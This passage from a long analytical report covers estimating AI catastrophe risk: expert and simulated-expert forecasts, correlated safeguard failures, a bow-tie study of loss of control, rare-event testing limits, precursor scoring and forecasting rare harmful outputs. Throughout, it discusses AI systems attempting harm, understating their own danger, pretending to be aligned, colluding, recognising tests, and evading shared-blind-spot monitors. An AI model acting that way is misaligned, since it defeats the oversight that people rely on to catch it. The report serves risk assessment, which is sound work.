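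Predicting a missing benchmark score is also easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because the other scores usually lie on both sides of the missing one and the panel can interpolate. On one benchmark, the largest error came where the hidden agent was better than all the agents the panel had been shown. An estimate for a catastrophe always extrapolates beyond the record in this way.

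There is more evidence that human experts disagree than that they are accurate. In an earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with the help of AI systems of different abilities. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by only 5 points, but this does not show which panel was right.

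Some estimates disagree because people interpret the question differently. When Lorenz and Fritz reproduced SaferAI's ransomware study, their simulated experts gave surprisingly low figures for the ransom. Most had started from the average over all victims, including the 70% who pay nothing, but the question was only about victims who pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

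Forecasters earn their track records on questions about whether an event will happen by a set date. Lorenz and Fritz cite research in which language models came close to the accuracy of human crowds on such questions. Estimates of small annual probabilities are much harder to score. If one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% a year and another at 3%, a year without a catastrophe favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.03.

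Many forecasts about AI are also conditional. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* includes a 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters about worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. Their median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made the ability to develop elite exploits widely available. Nobody can score the higher figure unless that assumption comes true.

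### AI systems as judges of AI risk

Simulated experts can supply thousands of estimates, but using AI systems to judge the risk from AI is partly circular. In SaferAI's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how much AI would help attackers. The same model's score on Cybench defined the state of the art on that benchmark, so Claude was in effect estimating how dangerous it was. Language models had also helped rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty.

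If a model lacks information about a method of attack, its estimate will omit that method, and so will the estimates of all five invented experts it plays. Lorenz and Fritz found that the choice of underlying model mattered more than the choice of expert. In the first round, estimates from different experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same expert played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panels had exchanged arguments, the difference between experts fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Close agreement within a panel at the end is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain its answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread in the first round and at the differences between models.

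A language model's agreement with human experts is only partly reassuring, because language models learn from what such experts have written. If the whole profession is wrong about something, a model trained on its reports will probably be wrong too.

The problem is worst for events like E1, in which an AI system attempts something harmful. A system inclined to do so might also understate the danger when asked, which would make its estimate least reliable when the risk was highest. A human reviewer can catch absurd values but would struggle to notice a consistent bias in hundreds of plausible ones. Using models from several developers would help somewhat, as long as the models did not share the same bias.

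### What averaging hides

A wide prior can show that an expert is unsure, and a prior with more than one peak can show that experts disagree, but an average shows neither. On the short version of Carlsmith's argument, Carlsmith's probability was about 5% and Soares's was 77%. The arithmetic mean of the two is 41% and the geometric mean is 20%. Neither person holds either view, and the choice of averaging rule changes the answer by a factor of about two.

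Averaging experts' estimates before combining the events also distorts the result. Suppose two experts estimate the probability that each barrier in the example tree fails. One gives 0.02 for both the technical limits (E2) and monitoring and response (E3), and the other gives 0.18 for both. The averages are 0.1, the values in the original tree, so the top event still has a probability of 0.003. But the first expert's own figures lead to 0.0011 and the second's to 0.0075, which average 0.0043. Both 0.003 and 0.0043 would meet a regulatory limit of 0.005, and neither would show that one of the experts thought the developer was well over it. SaferAI's simulation avoids the distortion from averaging first by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time.

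Disagreement between experts also affects how far the estimate should move when evidence arrives. Suppose one expert is sure that the annual probability of a serious attempt (E1) is 0.02, another is sure that it is 0.38, and the analyst trusts them equally. The average is 0.2. If an attempt happens in the first year, the second expert becomes 19 times as credible as the first, and the estimate rises to 0.36. If the analyst had recorded only a confident 0.2, the estimate would hardly change.

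Experts may also agree on every individual estimate and still disagree about the total risk. In a discussion under SaferAI's summary, one commenter argued that experts who accept the narrow estimates but reject the total must disagree with the model that connects them. Agreement on the estimates then obscures uncertainty about the model, which the organisers chose. The commenter would rather ask experts directly about total damage, so that they could account for effects the model omits. For example, profitable attacks may attract more criminals, and companies may spend more on defence as losses mount.

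SaferAI replied that experts who answer a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind, while a narrow question makes it easier to see what they disagree about. It also cited older studies in which breaking a question down improved the estimates, though it was unsure whether those findings apply to models like these. SaferAI would like to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to check the detailed model, but has so far lacked the time and money.

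## Correlated events

The fourth of the six conditions is that the primary events are independent given their true probabilities. Most current AI risk models assume this. Jackson and colleagues think the assumption is rarely justified, because an AI system's abilities tend to improve together. For example, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

Correlation can enter a fault tree in two ways. A common cause can make several events more likely at once, which changes the probability of the top event. Or the events may be independent, but the estimates of their probabilities may all be wrong in the same direction, perhaps because one overconfident expert supplied them. Such shared errors mainly affect how uncertain the top event's probability is and how much it should change when evidence arrives.

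### A shared condition in the example tree

In the first branch of the example tree, a catastrophe occurs only if an AI system attempts harm (E1), the technical limits fail (E2), and monitoring and response fail (E3). Suppose that in 5% of years the developer's main model is much better at hacking and concealment than the developer realises (condition C). Such a model might attempt harm more often, get past the limits more often and hide more of what it does. The probabilities below are illustrative, like those in the original tree.

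| Event | Overall | If C holds | If C does not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1. Harmful attempt | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.168 |
| E2. Technical limits fail | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0737 |
| E3. Monitoring and response fail | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0737 |

Here E2 and E3 count as happening in any year in which the barrier would fail if a system tested it. Each event keeps its original overall probability. For E2, that is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.0737 = 0.1. The events are independent once we know whether C holds, so the probability of all three is

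0.05 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.168 × 0.0737 × 0.0737 ≈ 0.0153.

This is nearly eight times the original 0.002, and the rare years in which C holds account for 94% of it. The probability of the top event rises from 0.003 to 0.016, or from one catastrophe in about 330 years to one in about 60. Yet the correlations between the events are so small that an analyst who looked at the events in pairs might well have ignored them. The correlation coefficient is 0.15 between the two barrier failures and 0.13 between an attempt and either failure.

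The rule of multiplying conditional probabilities still holds, but the problem is how those probabilities are estimated. The example tree needs the probability that monitoring fails when a real attempt has got past the limits. A developer would probably estimate it by staging attacks, and a staged attack takes place whether or not C holds. Suppose monitoring misses one staged attack in ten, averaged over good years and bad, but real attempts are concentrated in the bad years. Under the probabilities in the table, the limits fail in 18% of years with a real attempt, and when they do, monitoring fails 43% of the time.

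A shared condition also changes what the developer should conclude from a single failure. If the developer learns only that the technical limits would have failed this year, the probability of C rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and the probability that monitoring would fail rises from 0.10 to 0.23. If the events were independent, the probability for monitoring would stay at 0.10. A developer who fixes the limits but doesn't update the estimate for monitoring therefore underestimates the chance that monitoring would fail.

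### Bounds and the beta-factor model

If an analyst knows the overall probability of each event but not how the events depend on each other, the first branch could have any probability from 0 to 0.1. It would be 0 if the three events never all happened in the same year. It can't exceed 0.1, because all three can't happen together more often than the least likely of them happens. If the analyst is confident that one failure never makes another less likely, the lower bound rises to 0.002, the figure for independence, which is still only a fiftieth of the upper bound.

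Under an OR gate, shared causes have the opposite effect. The six battery events in the re-entry tree each have a prior mean of 0.023. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.131, but if they always happen together, it is 0.023. Assuming independence therefore tends to make the estimate too high for the re-entry tree, where every gate is an OR gate, and too low for a system protected by several barriers.

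Nuclear engineers have long needed something more useful than these bounds. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, stress that common causes can defeat redundancy. The beta-factor model is a simple way to include them. It divides a component's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the similar components at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each component separately. For k components, the probability that all fail is approximately

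βp + ((1 − β)p)^k.

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the probability that two barriers both fail is 0.018, compared with 0.01 under independence. For three barriers, the figures are 0.011 and 0.001. Adding more barriers of the same kind hardly helps, because the probability can never fall below βp, which is 0.01. Ignoring common causes underestimates the risk by a larger factor when the barriers are more reliable. If each of two barriers fails once in a thousand trials, a β of 0.1 makes a joint failure about a hundred times more likely than under independence.

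Engineers look for possible common causes in what the components share, such as their design, installation, maintenance or surroundings. AI safeguards may share an underlying model, training data, a set of tests or the staff who respond to alerts. Nuclear analysts can use decades of plant records to estimate how often common causes lead to failures, and they often use more detailed models than this one. Jackson and colleagues find that near misses in AI are poorly documented, so β would have to be estimated by judgement.

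The beta-factor model also covers only part of the problem in the example tree. For the two barriers, condition C is equivalent to a β of about 0.16. If C affected the barriers but not attempts, the branch would have a probability of 0.0046. The probability rises further, to 0.0153, because C also makes attempts more common in the years when the barriers are weak. Similarly, an earthquake can start an accident at a nuclear plant and damage the equipment that should contain it.

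### Estimates that are wrong together

So far, C could be true one year and false the next. Suppose instead that C is a lasting fact about how the developer builds its models, like the misalignment in the earlier example, and has a 5% chance of being true. The probability of at least one catastrophe through the first branch in ten years then falls from 14% to 5.7%.

If C lasts, ten years without a catastrophe also reduce the estimate for the eleventh year from 0.0153 to 0.0014, because a developer with the problem would have had only a 3% chance of avoiding one for that long. A lasting unknown condition behaves like a mistake that affects every year's estimate. If C instead varies from year to year and its probability is known, ten years without a catastrophe don't change the estimate for the eleventh.

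The six battery events show how much such shared uncertainty can matter with real priors. All six have the prior Beta(2.70, 113.7), but De Persis and colleagues treat their probabilities as separate unknowns, so learning that one is lower than expected does not change the estimates of the others. Yet an expert who is too pessimistic about one way a battery can burst may be too pessimistic about all of them. The opposite extreme is to assume that the six events share a single unknown probability. The table compares the two assumptions.

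| Assumption about the six battery probabilities | Chance of at least one battery event, before the flights | After five safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent probabilities | 0.131 | 0.126 |
| One shared probability | 0.129 | 0.104 |

With independent probabilities, each prior receives five observations without an event. With one shared probability, each flight provides six observations of it, so the five flights provide thirty and the posterior is Beta(2.70, 143.7). The estimate falls by 19%, compared with 4% for independent probabilities. The shared prior is also much less certain, giving the combined probability a standard deviation of 0.071, compared with 0.030 for six independent priors.

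Five flights without a battery event cannot show which assumption is better, so the expert must judge that too. The truth is probably in between. Neither version covers dependence between the events themselves, such as a short circuit overheating a cell.

### A bow-tie study of loss of control

A preprint published in June 2026 shows how leaving out both sorts of correlation can affect a model of AI risk. It uses a bow-tie diagram to estimate the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The left side of the diagram has six threats, including runaway self-improvement, deception by AI systems and the disabling of off-switches. Each threat has a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 and must get past two or three barriers, which fail with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.65.

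The researchers multiply the probabilities along each branch and add the six results. The branch for deception, for example, contributes 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.027. They give each of the 23 inputs on this side a range, then draw a value for each one independently, 1,000 times.

An interval of about three percentage points is implausibly narrow for a forecast that runs to 2070. It is narrow mostly because the model draws its 23 inputs independently, so values that are too high usually cancel values that are too low, but the researchers treat it as a sign that the model is robust. In the study's own sensitivity test, moving all six threat probabilities together from the bottom to the top of their ranges, with the barriers held fixed, raises the estimate from 8.2% to 17.9%. These figures use the ends of the ranges, so they are not directly comparable with a 90% interval, but they involve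 only six of the 23 inputs. If all 23 were too high or too low together, the same ranges would give a 90% interval from about 6% to 23%.

Errors in the same direction are quite likely, because the researchers inferred many of the ranges from the same few reports, including Carlsmith's. They also enter the same safeguard separately in several branches. AI alignment techniques appear in three, as do limits on computing power and model size. In one run of the simulation, alignment techniques may work well against deception and badly against self-improvement simply because the computer drew two different numbers. Using one number for each repeated safeguard would widen the interval by about a fifth, much less than an error common to all the inputs would.

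The central estimate is more sensitive to whether barriers in the same branch fail together. Three barriers are meant to keep deception from leading to loss of control: training that makes a system accept correction, monitoring of its behaviour and internal workings, and alignment techniques. A system that deceives its developers well enough might defeat all three. If the barriers in every branch failed together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the central inputs would add up to about 38%, three times the published figure. The researchers acknowledge that assuming independence could lead them to underestimate correlated failures.

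### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much correlation matters with ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. To see which is closer to reality, Dung and Mai check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail.

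The cheapest and most established techniques turn out to share most of their weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A variant uses ratings from another AI system, and in "weak-to-strong" training a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
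- Models learn early in their development to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training, for instance on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models carry over what they learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

The other two techniques are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems, which is the only difference among the three.

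Some pairs of techniques seem less likely to fail together, such as AI debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. It may come too late to catch early deception, but Dung and Mai think it could still work under several conditions that would defeat debate. Both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, as is every other technique they compare except "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Nobody has yet shown that debate can be built into the usual way of training leading models.

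Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and parts of it are unsettled. For example, their table lists iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as not vulnerable to deception and collusion, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both. The comparison suggests where to put common causes in a belief network, but it contains no probabilities, so an analyst would still have to estimate how likely each condition is and how often it would defeat each technique. Since all seven techniques aim to make the model itself safe, the results bear more on attempts (E1) than on limits and monitoring (E2 and E3).

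Measurements of errors in language models are more relevant to monitoring, because developers often use one model to check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Models used as graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they would also have made. A monitor with the same weakness would pass the errors it shared with the system it was checking.

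Asking more models has limited benefit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the test questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to choose groups of five models that would make different mistakes. Their most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per hundred questions by majority vote, against 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou attribute the modest gain partly to how similar the available models are, although the 38 they tested came from 20 providers.

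Software engineers have faced this problem for decades. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs also fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, without consulting each other. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

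Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. A majority vote of three programs still removed about two-thirds of the failures, failing on 131 inputs compared with 387 for the average program. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input in a million.

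Exam questions and missile-defence programs are only indirect evidence about safeguards. Some of the shared errors come from the task rather than from similarities between models, and Ron and colleagues traced most of those they found to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. This is hardly reassuring for safeguards, because the experiments draw test cases at random, whereas an attacker, or an AI system trying to evade control, can look for cases that are difficult for every safeguard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a related danger in software security, where similar models that write, defend and test a program can all miss the same flaw because they share a blind spot.

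Testing the safeguards directly would give better evidence, but only if they fail fairly often. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that if testers cannot make a safeguard fail, they cannot find out whether it fails at the same time as another. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli at NASA similarly concluded that when programs must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that they fail independently. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand tests, and their failures are independent, both should fail together about once in a million tests. A developer who has seen no joint failure in ten thousand tests therefore has little evidence about whether joint failures are ten times more common than that.

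### How much evidence is in a cluster?

Correlation also affects how much weight the observations deserve. Suppose an analyst has n observations in clusters of m, and any two observations in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ. For estimating an average, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. This number is the effective sample size.

Forecasts by language models are a simple example of correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, whereas typical correlations between human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, three forecasters are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones. Asking models from several developers for an estimate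 may therefore add little to asking one.

Correlation between test runs can make the effective sample size much smaller than the number of runs. Suppose a developer runs the same model 1,200 times in one test environment, and the runs have a correlation of 0.1. The runs form a single cluster with an effective sample size of 1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.1), or about 10. More runs in that environment would hardly help, because the effective size of one cluster can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and 1/ρ is 10 here. Spreading the 1,200 runs over 120 unrelated environments, with ten runs in each, would raise the effective sample size to about 630.

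The difference has a large effect on a Bayesian update. Suppose the prior for a failure of the technical limits (E2) is Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.1, and the limits hold in all 1,200 runs. The posterior mean is 0.0008 if the analyst counts every run as an independent trial, but 0.05, about sixty times higher, if the analyst counts them as ten trials. Scaling the count this way is an approximation, and ρ is hard to know. A correlation of 0.01 would make the runs equivalent to about 92 trials, and a correlation of 0.5 would make them equivalent to two. When no run has failed, the results contain no information about how strongly failures cluster, so the analyst has to estimate ρ from other tests or by judgement.

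The 38 models in Tieman and Markou's data form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so the pairs are clustered and don't provide 703 independent pieces of evidence. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled whole models instead of pairs to estimate the uncertainty of their results. They also mention the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case in which hundreds of agents acted together. If agents are nearly identical, an analyst should not count them as separate observations either.

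This is consistent with the battery events, where a shared probability made five flights count for more. If six events have the same unknown probability but otherwise happen independently, each one provides new information about it. But if 1,200 runs share a model and an environment, many of them repeat the same information.

### What a belief network needs to be told

A belief network can represent all of these dependencies. Condition C and each safeguard shared by several branches get their own nodes. If several estimates may be wrong together, the analyst can draw arrows from one uncertain quantity to each of the unknown probabilities. After one barrier is observed to fail, the network then updates the estimates for the others.

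The analyst still has to estimate the numbers that go into the network. Besides the three overall probabilities, these are the probability of C and the probability of each event when C holds. The result is sensitive to these estimates. If everything else in the first two columns of the table stays the same, lowering the probability of C from 0.05 to 0.01 gives the branch a probability of 0.0046. Raising it to 0.1 gives 0.029, more than six times as high. Both results are consistent with the same overall record for each event taken separately.

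If C is a property of the model in use, the developer needs evidence from many models to estimate how often C holds. Thousands of tests on one model might show that C holds for that model, for instance if the technical limits fail in 60% of tests instead of 7%. Those tests would provide little evidence about the next model, because they all come from one cluster.

If nobody suspects C, the network will have no node for it, and the calculation will return 0.002 without showing that a cause is missing. One precaution is to add a beta factor for unknown shared causes and report several figures side by side. With β = 0.1 for the two barriers, the first branch has a probability of 0.0036, and it cannot exceed 0.1 however strongly the barrier failures depend on each other. A regulator with a limit of 0.005 could then see that the developer meets it if the barriers fail independently, and also with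 a modest allowance for common causes, but would exceed it if condition C were real.

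## Rare events and changing systems

The fifth of the six conditions is that every trial is of the same system. Even ESA's five near-identical vehicles met this condition only roughly. AI developers replace their models within months, and users keep finding new uses for them. The rarer an event is, the longer a system would have to stay the same before anyone could learn much about the event from the system's record.

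### What a run without failures shows

Suppose an event has probability p on each trial and does not happen in n independent trials. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an event doesn't happen in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is 0.003, because with any higher probability, a run without the event would have been less than 5% likely. Supporting a bound of one in a million takes about three million trials without the event. If the event happens once in 1,000 trials, the bound rises to 0.0047. The example tree gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.003 a year, so a developer would need about 1,000 years without one to support that figure from the record alone.

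The bound does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. A statement like that requires a prior, and the choice of prior can matter more than the trials:

| Prior | Prior mean | Mean after 1,000 clean trials | Mean after 1,000 trials with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

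Analysts often use the first two priors when they want to assume as little as possible. The third prior's parameters add up to only one imaginary trial, but after 1,000 clean trials its posterior mean is a hundred times lower than the uniform prior's. Clean trials add only to the parameter b, so after n of them the posterior mean is roughly a/n, and a comes entirely from the prior. Further clean trials lower all three estimates without bringing them proportionally closer together. A single event would narrow the ratios between them because it adds 1 to each a.

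### The limits of testing

In the early 1990s, software engineers were worried about computers in aircraft and nuclear plants that had to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows only that a system has run for a time t0 without failing. If failures come at a constant but unknown rate, the probability that the system runs for a further time t is

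t0 / (t0 + t).

Civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. A system that has run for a given time without failing has only even odds of lasting as long again, so an observer who wanted to establish a median time to failure of a billion hours would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

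Repairing faults as they appear does little to shorten the testing needed. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later repair helps less. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, reaching the 130th failure took nearly 12 times as much testing as reaching the 40th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in six programs until the predicted failure rate was low enough for an aircraft. The last fault to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

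Any confidence that testing can't provide has to come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million hours before the test begins. A developer might base such a belief on its earlier products. But if all n earlier products were safe enough, and the observer starts with no opinion about the developer's methods, the probability that the next product will also be safe enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe enough models, there is still a one in seven chance that the sixth won't be, and this assumes that the sixth is the same kind of product as the others.

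AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run millions of short tests in parallel. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But they added that once tests are easy to run, doubts about the test itself matter more, such as whether the software that runs it and judges the answers can be trusted.

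A small doubt of this kind can outweigh a large number of tests. Suppose the probability that the technical limits fail (E2) has the prior Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.1, and there is a 1% chance that the test is faulty and would report success whatever happened. After 100 clean tests, the estimate for E2 falls to 0.019. After 1,000, it is back up to 0.054, because the long run of clean results has raised the probability that the test is faulty from 1% to 53%.

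### Conservative Bayesian inference

An analyst who distrusts any particular prior can state only the beliefs that the evidence supports and then use the worst prior consistent with them. This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, apply a version that needs a single belief: the probability θ that the system will never fail in the relevant way. After n clean trials, the mean of the failure probability is at most

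(1 − θ)/(θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))^n.

The worst prior places all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a single failure rate. The clean run would nearly rule out a high rate, and a very low rate would add little risk. The worst rate is close to 1/(n + 1), which is just low enough for the system to have had a good chance of passing all n tests. With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.00004.

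Few people would claim a 90% chance that an AI safeguard can never fail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a weaker belief, namely confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than a design target ε. The developer wants to show that it is no higher than some less demanding limit u. The worst prior then puts θ exactly at the target and the rest just above the limit, so after n clean trials the developer can have a confidence of at least

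θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − u)^n].

In the example tree, the safeguards against misuse fail (E5) with a probability of 0.02. Suppose the developer designed them to fail only one time in 500 and wants 95% confidence that the true figure is no worse than 0.02. The number of clean tests required depends on how confident the developer was beforehand:

| Prior confidence that the safeguards meet the target | Clean tests needed |
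|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 162 |
| 0.1 | 283 |

The 3/n rule, which uses no prior belief, requires about 150. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Under the 3/n rule, a developer needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A developer who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

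With this method, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim better than the target ε, because the stated beliefs don't cover lower values. Failures also greatly increase the testing required. For a stricter safety claim with one fatality on record, the method requires 3.9 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, which is 16 times the classical figure.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that no single prior is the most conservative for every purpose. In the middle row of the table, the prior that minimises confidence in the 0.02 limit gives E5 a mean of 0.0029 after the 162 tests. Another prior, also consistent with the developer's beliefs, gives 0.0037, so an analyst who used the first prior to report a "conservative" mean would be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad also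 cite work in which small departures from independent trials changed the results significantly, which is a particular concern for clustered AI tests.

### Learning from precursors

Precursors are more common than accidents, so they can provide evidence sooner. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its precursor programme after Lewis and colleagues recommended analysing such events and the inquiry into Three Mile Island called for systematic study of operating experience. Plant operators must report certain events. The programme screens out about 85% of these reports and scores the rest using a risk model of the plant.

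If an event such as a loss of outside power has started a possible accident, the score is the probability that the reactor core would be damaged, given that event and any accompanying equipment failures. If equipment was out of order but nothing started an accident, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the equipment was out of order. An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand.

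The same scoring works on the example tree:

| Observation | Score |
|---|---|
| A system attempts serious harm and the technical limits block it | p2p3 = 0.01 |
| The limits fail, but monitoring and response contain the action | p3 = 0.1 |
| Someone attempts catastrophic misuse and the safeguards hold | p5 = 0.02 |
| The limits are switched off for a month, with no attempt | 0.0015 |

The last score is the product of a month's share of the annual probability of an attempt, the 0.9 increase in the probability that the limits fail, and p3. All four would be significant precursors by the NRC's standard, because the barriers in the example tree are much less reliable than a nuclear plant's. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face could be scored this way.

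Scoring precursors by risk is more informative than counting them. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors at US nuclear plants between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator who tracked only the number of precursors could easily miss a change in the few that carry most of the risk.

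Precursor analysis assumes that the risk model is right about the barriers that did not fail. If the tree puts p3 at 0.1 but the hidden condition C from the previous section makes monitoring fail 43% of the time after a real breach, the second event in the table should score 0.43. Adding up the scores also overstates the risk, because a barrier that held is still counted as one that might have failed. In the first branch of the example tree, the near-miss scores would add up to an average of 0.0036 a year, while the branch's actual probability is 0.002.

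A falling number of precursors is poor evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues discuss "disengagements", occasions on which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss real danger. They may also pay less attention as the car improves, and a company has a reason to discourage disengagements if regulators judge it by them. Similarly, if an AI developer recorded fewer harmful attempts each year, its systems might be attempting less harm, or its staff and monitors might be detecting less of it.

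### Testing barriers separately

A developer can find out whether a barrier works without waiting for a real attempt. Butler and Finelli point out that testing becomes feasible when a system rarely receives an input but engineers can test it quickly. In their example, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing, but one that receives one input a month would need 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Barriers against AI catastrophes are closer to the second case. In the example tree, the technical limits face a serious attempt about once in five years, but a developer could stage hundreds of attempts in a week.

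Testing barriers separately also takes far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose a developer wants to show that two barriers fail together no more than once in a million attempts. Testing the pair together would take three million trials without a joint failure. If each barrier fails at most once in a thousand attempts and their failures are independent, 3,000 trials of each without a failure are enough.

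The saving depends on the failures being independent, since a common cause with β = 0.1 would make joint failures about a hundred times more frequent. The staged attempts must also resemble real ones, which is doubtful if the system can tell it is being tested. Separate tests of E2 and E3 provide no evidence about how often a system attempts harm (E1).

### Extrapolating from the worst test results

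A test that produces no failures may still show how close the system came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test. A language model can answer the same query in different ways, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A query with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once. But a developer can often calculate the probability directly from the model's output probabilities, or estimate it by repeating the query many times.

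The method looks at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assumes that for high scores

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.002, and the worst in a million about 0.065. A developer who tried each of 1,000 queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

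To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while predictions from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, because some of the misses were large.

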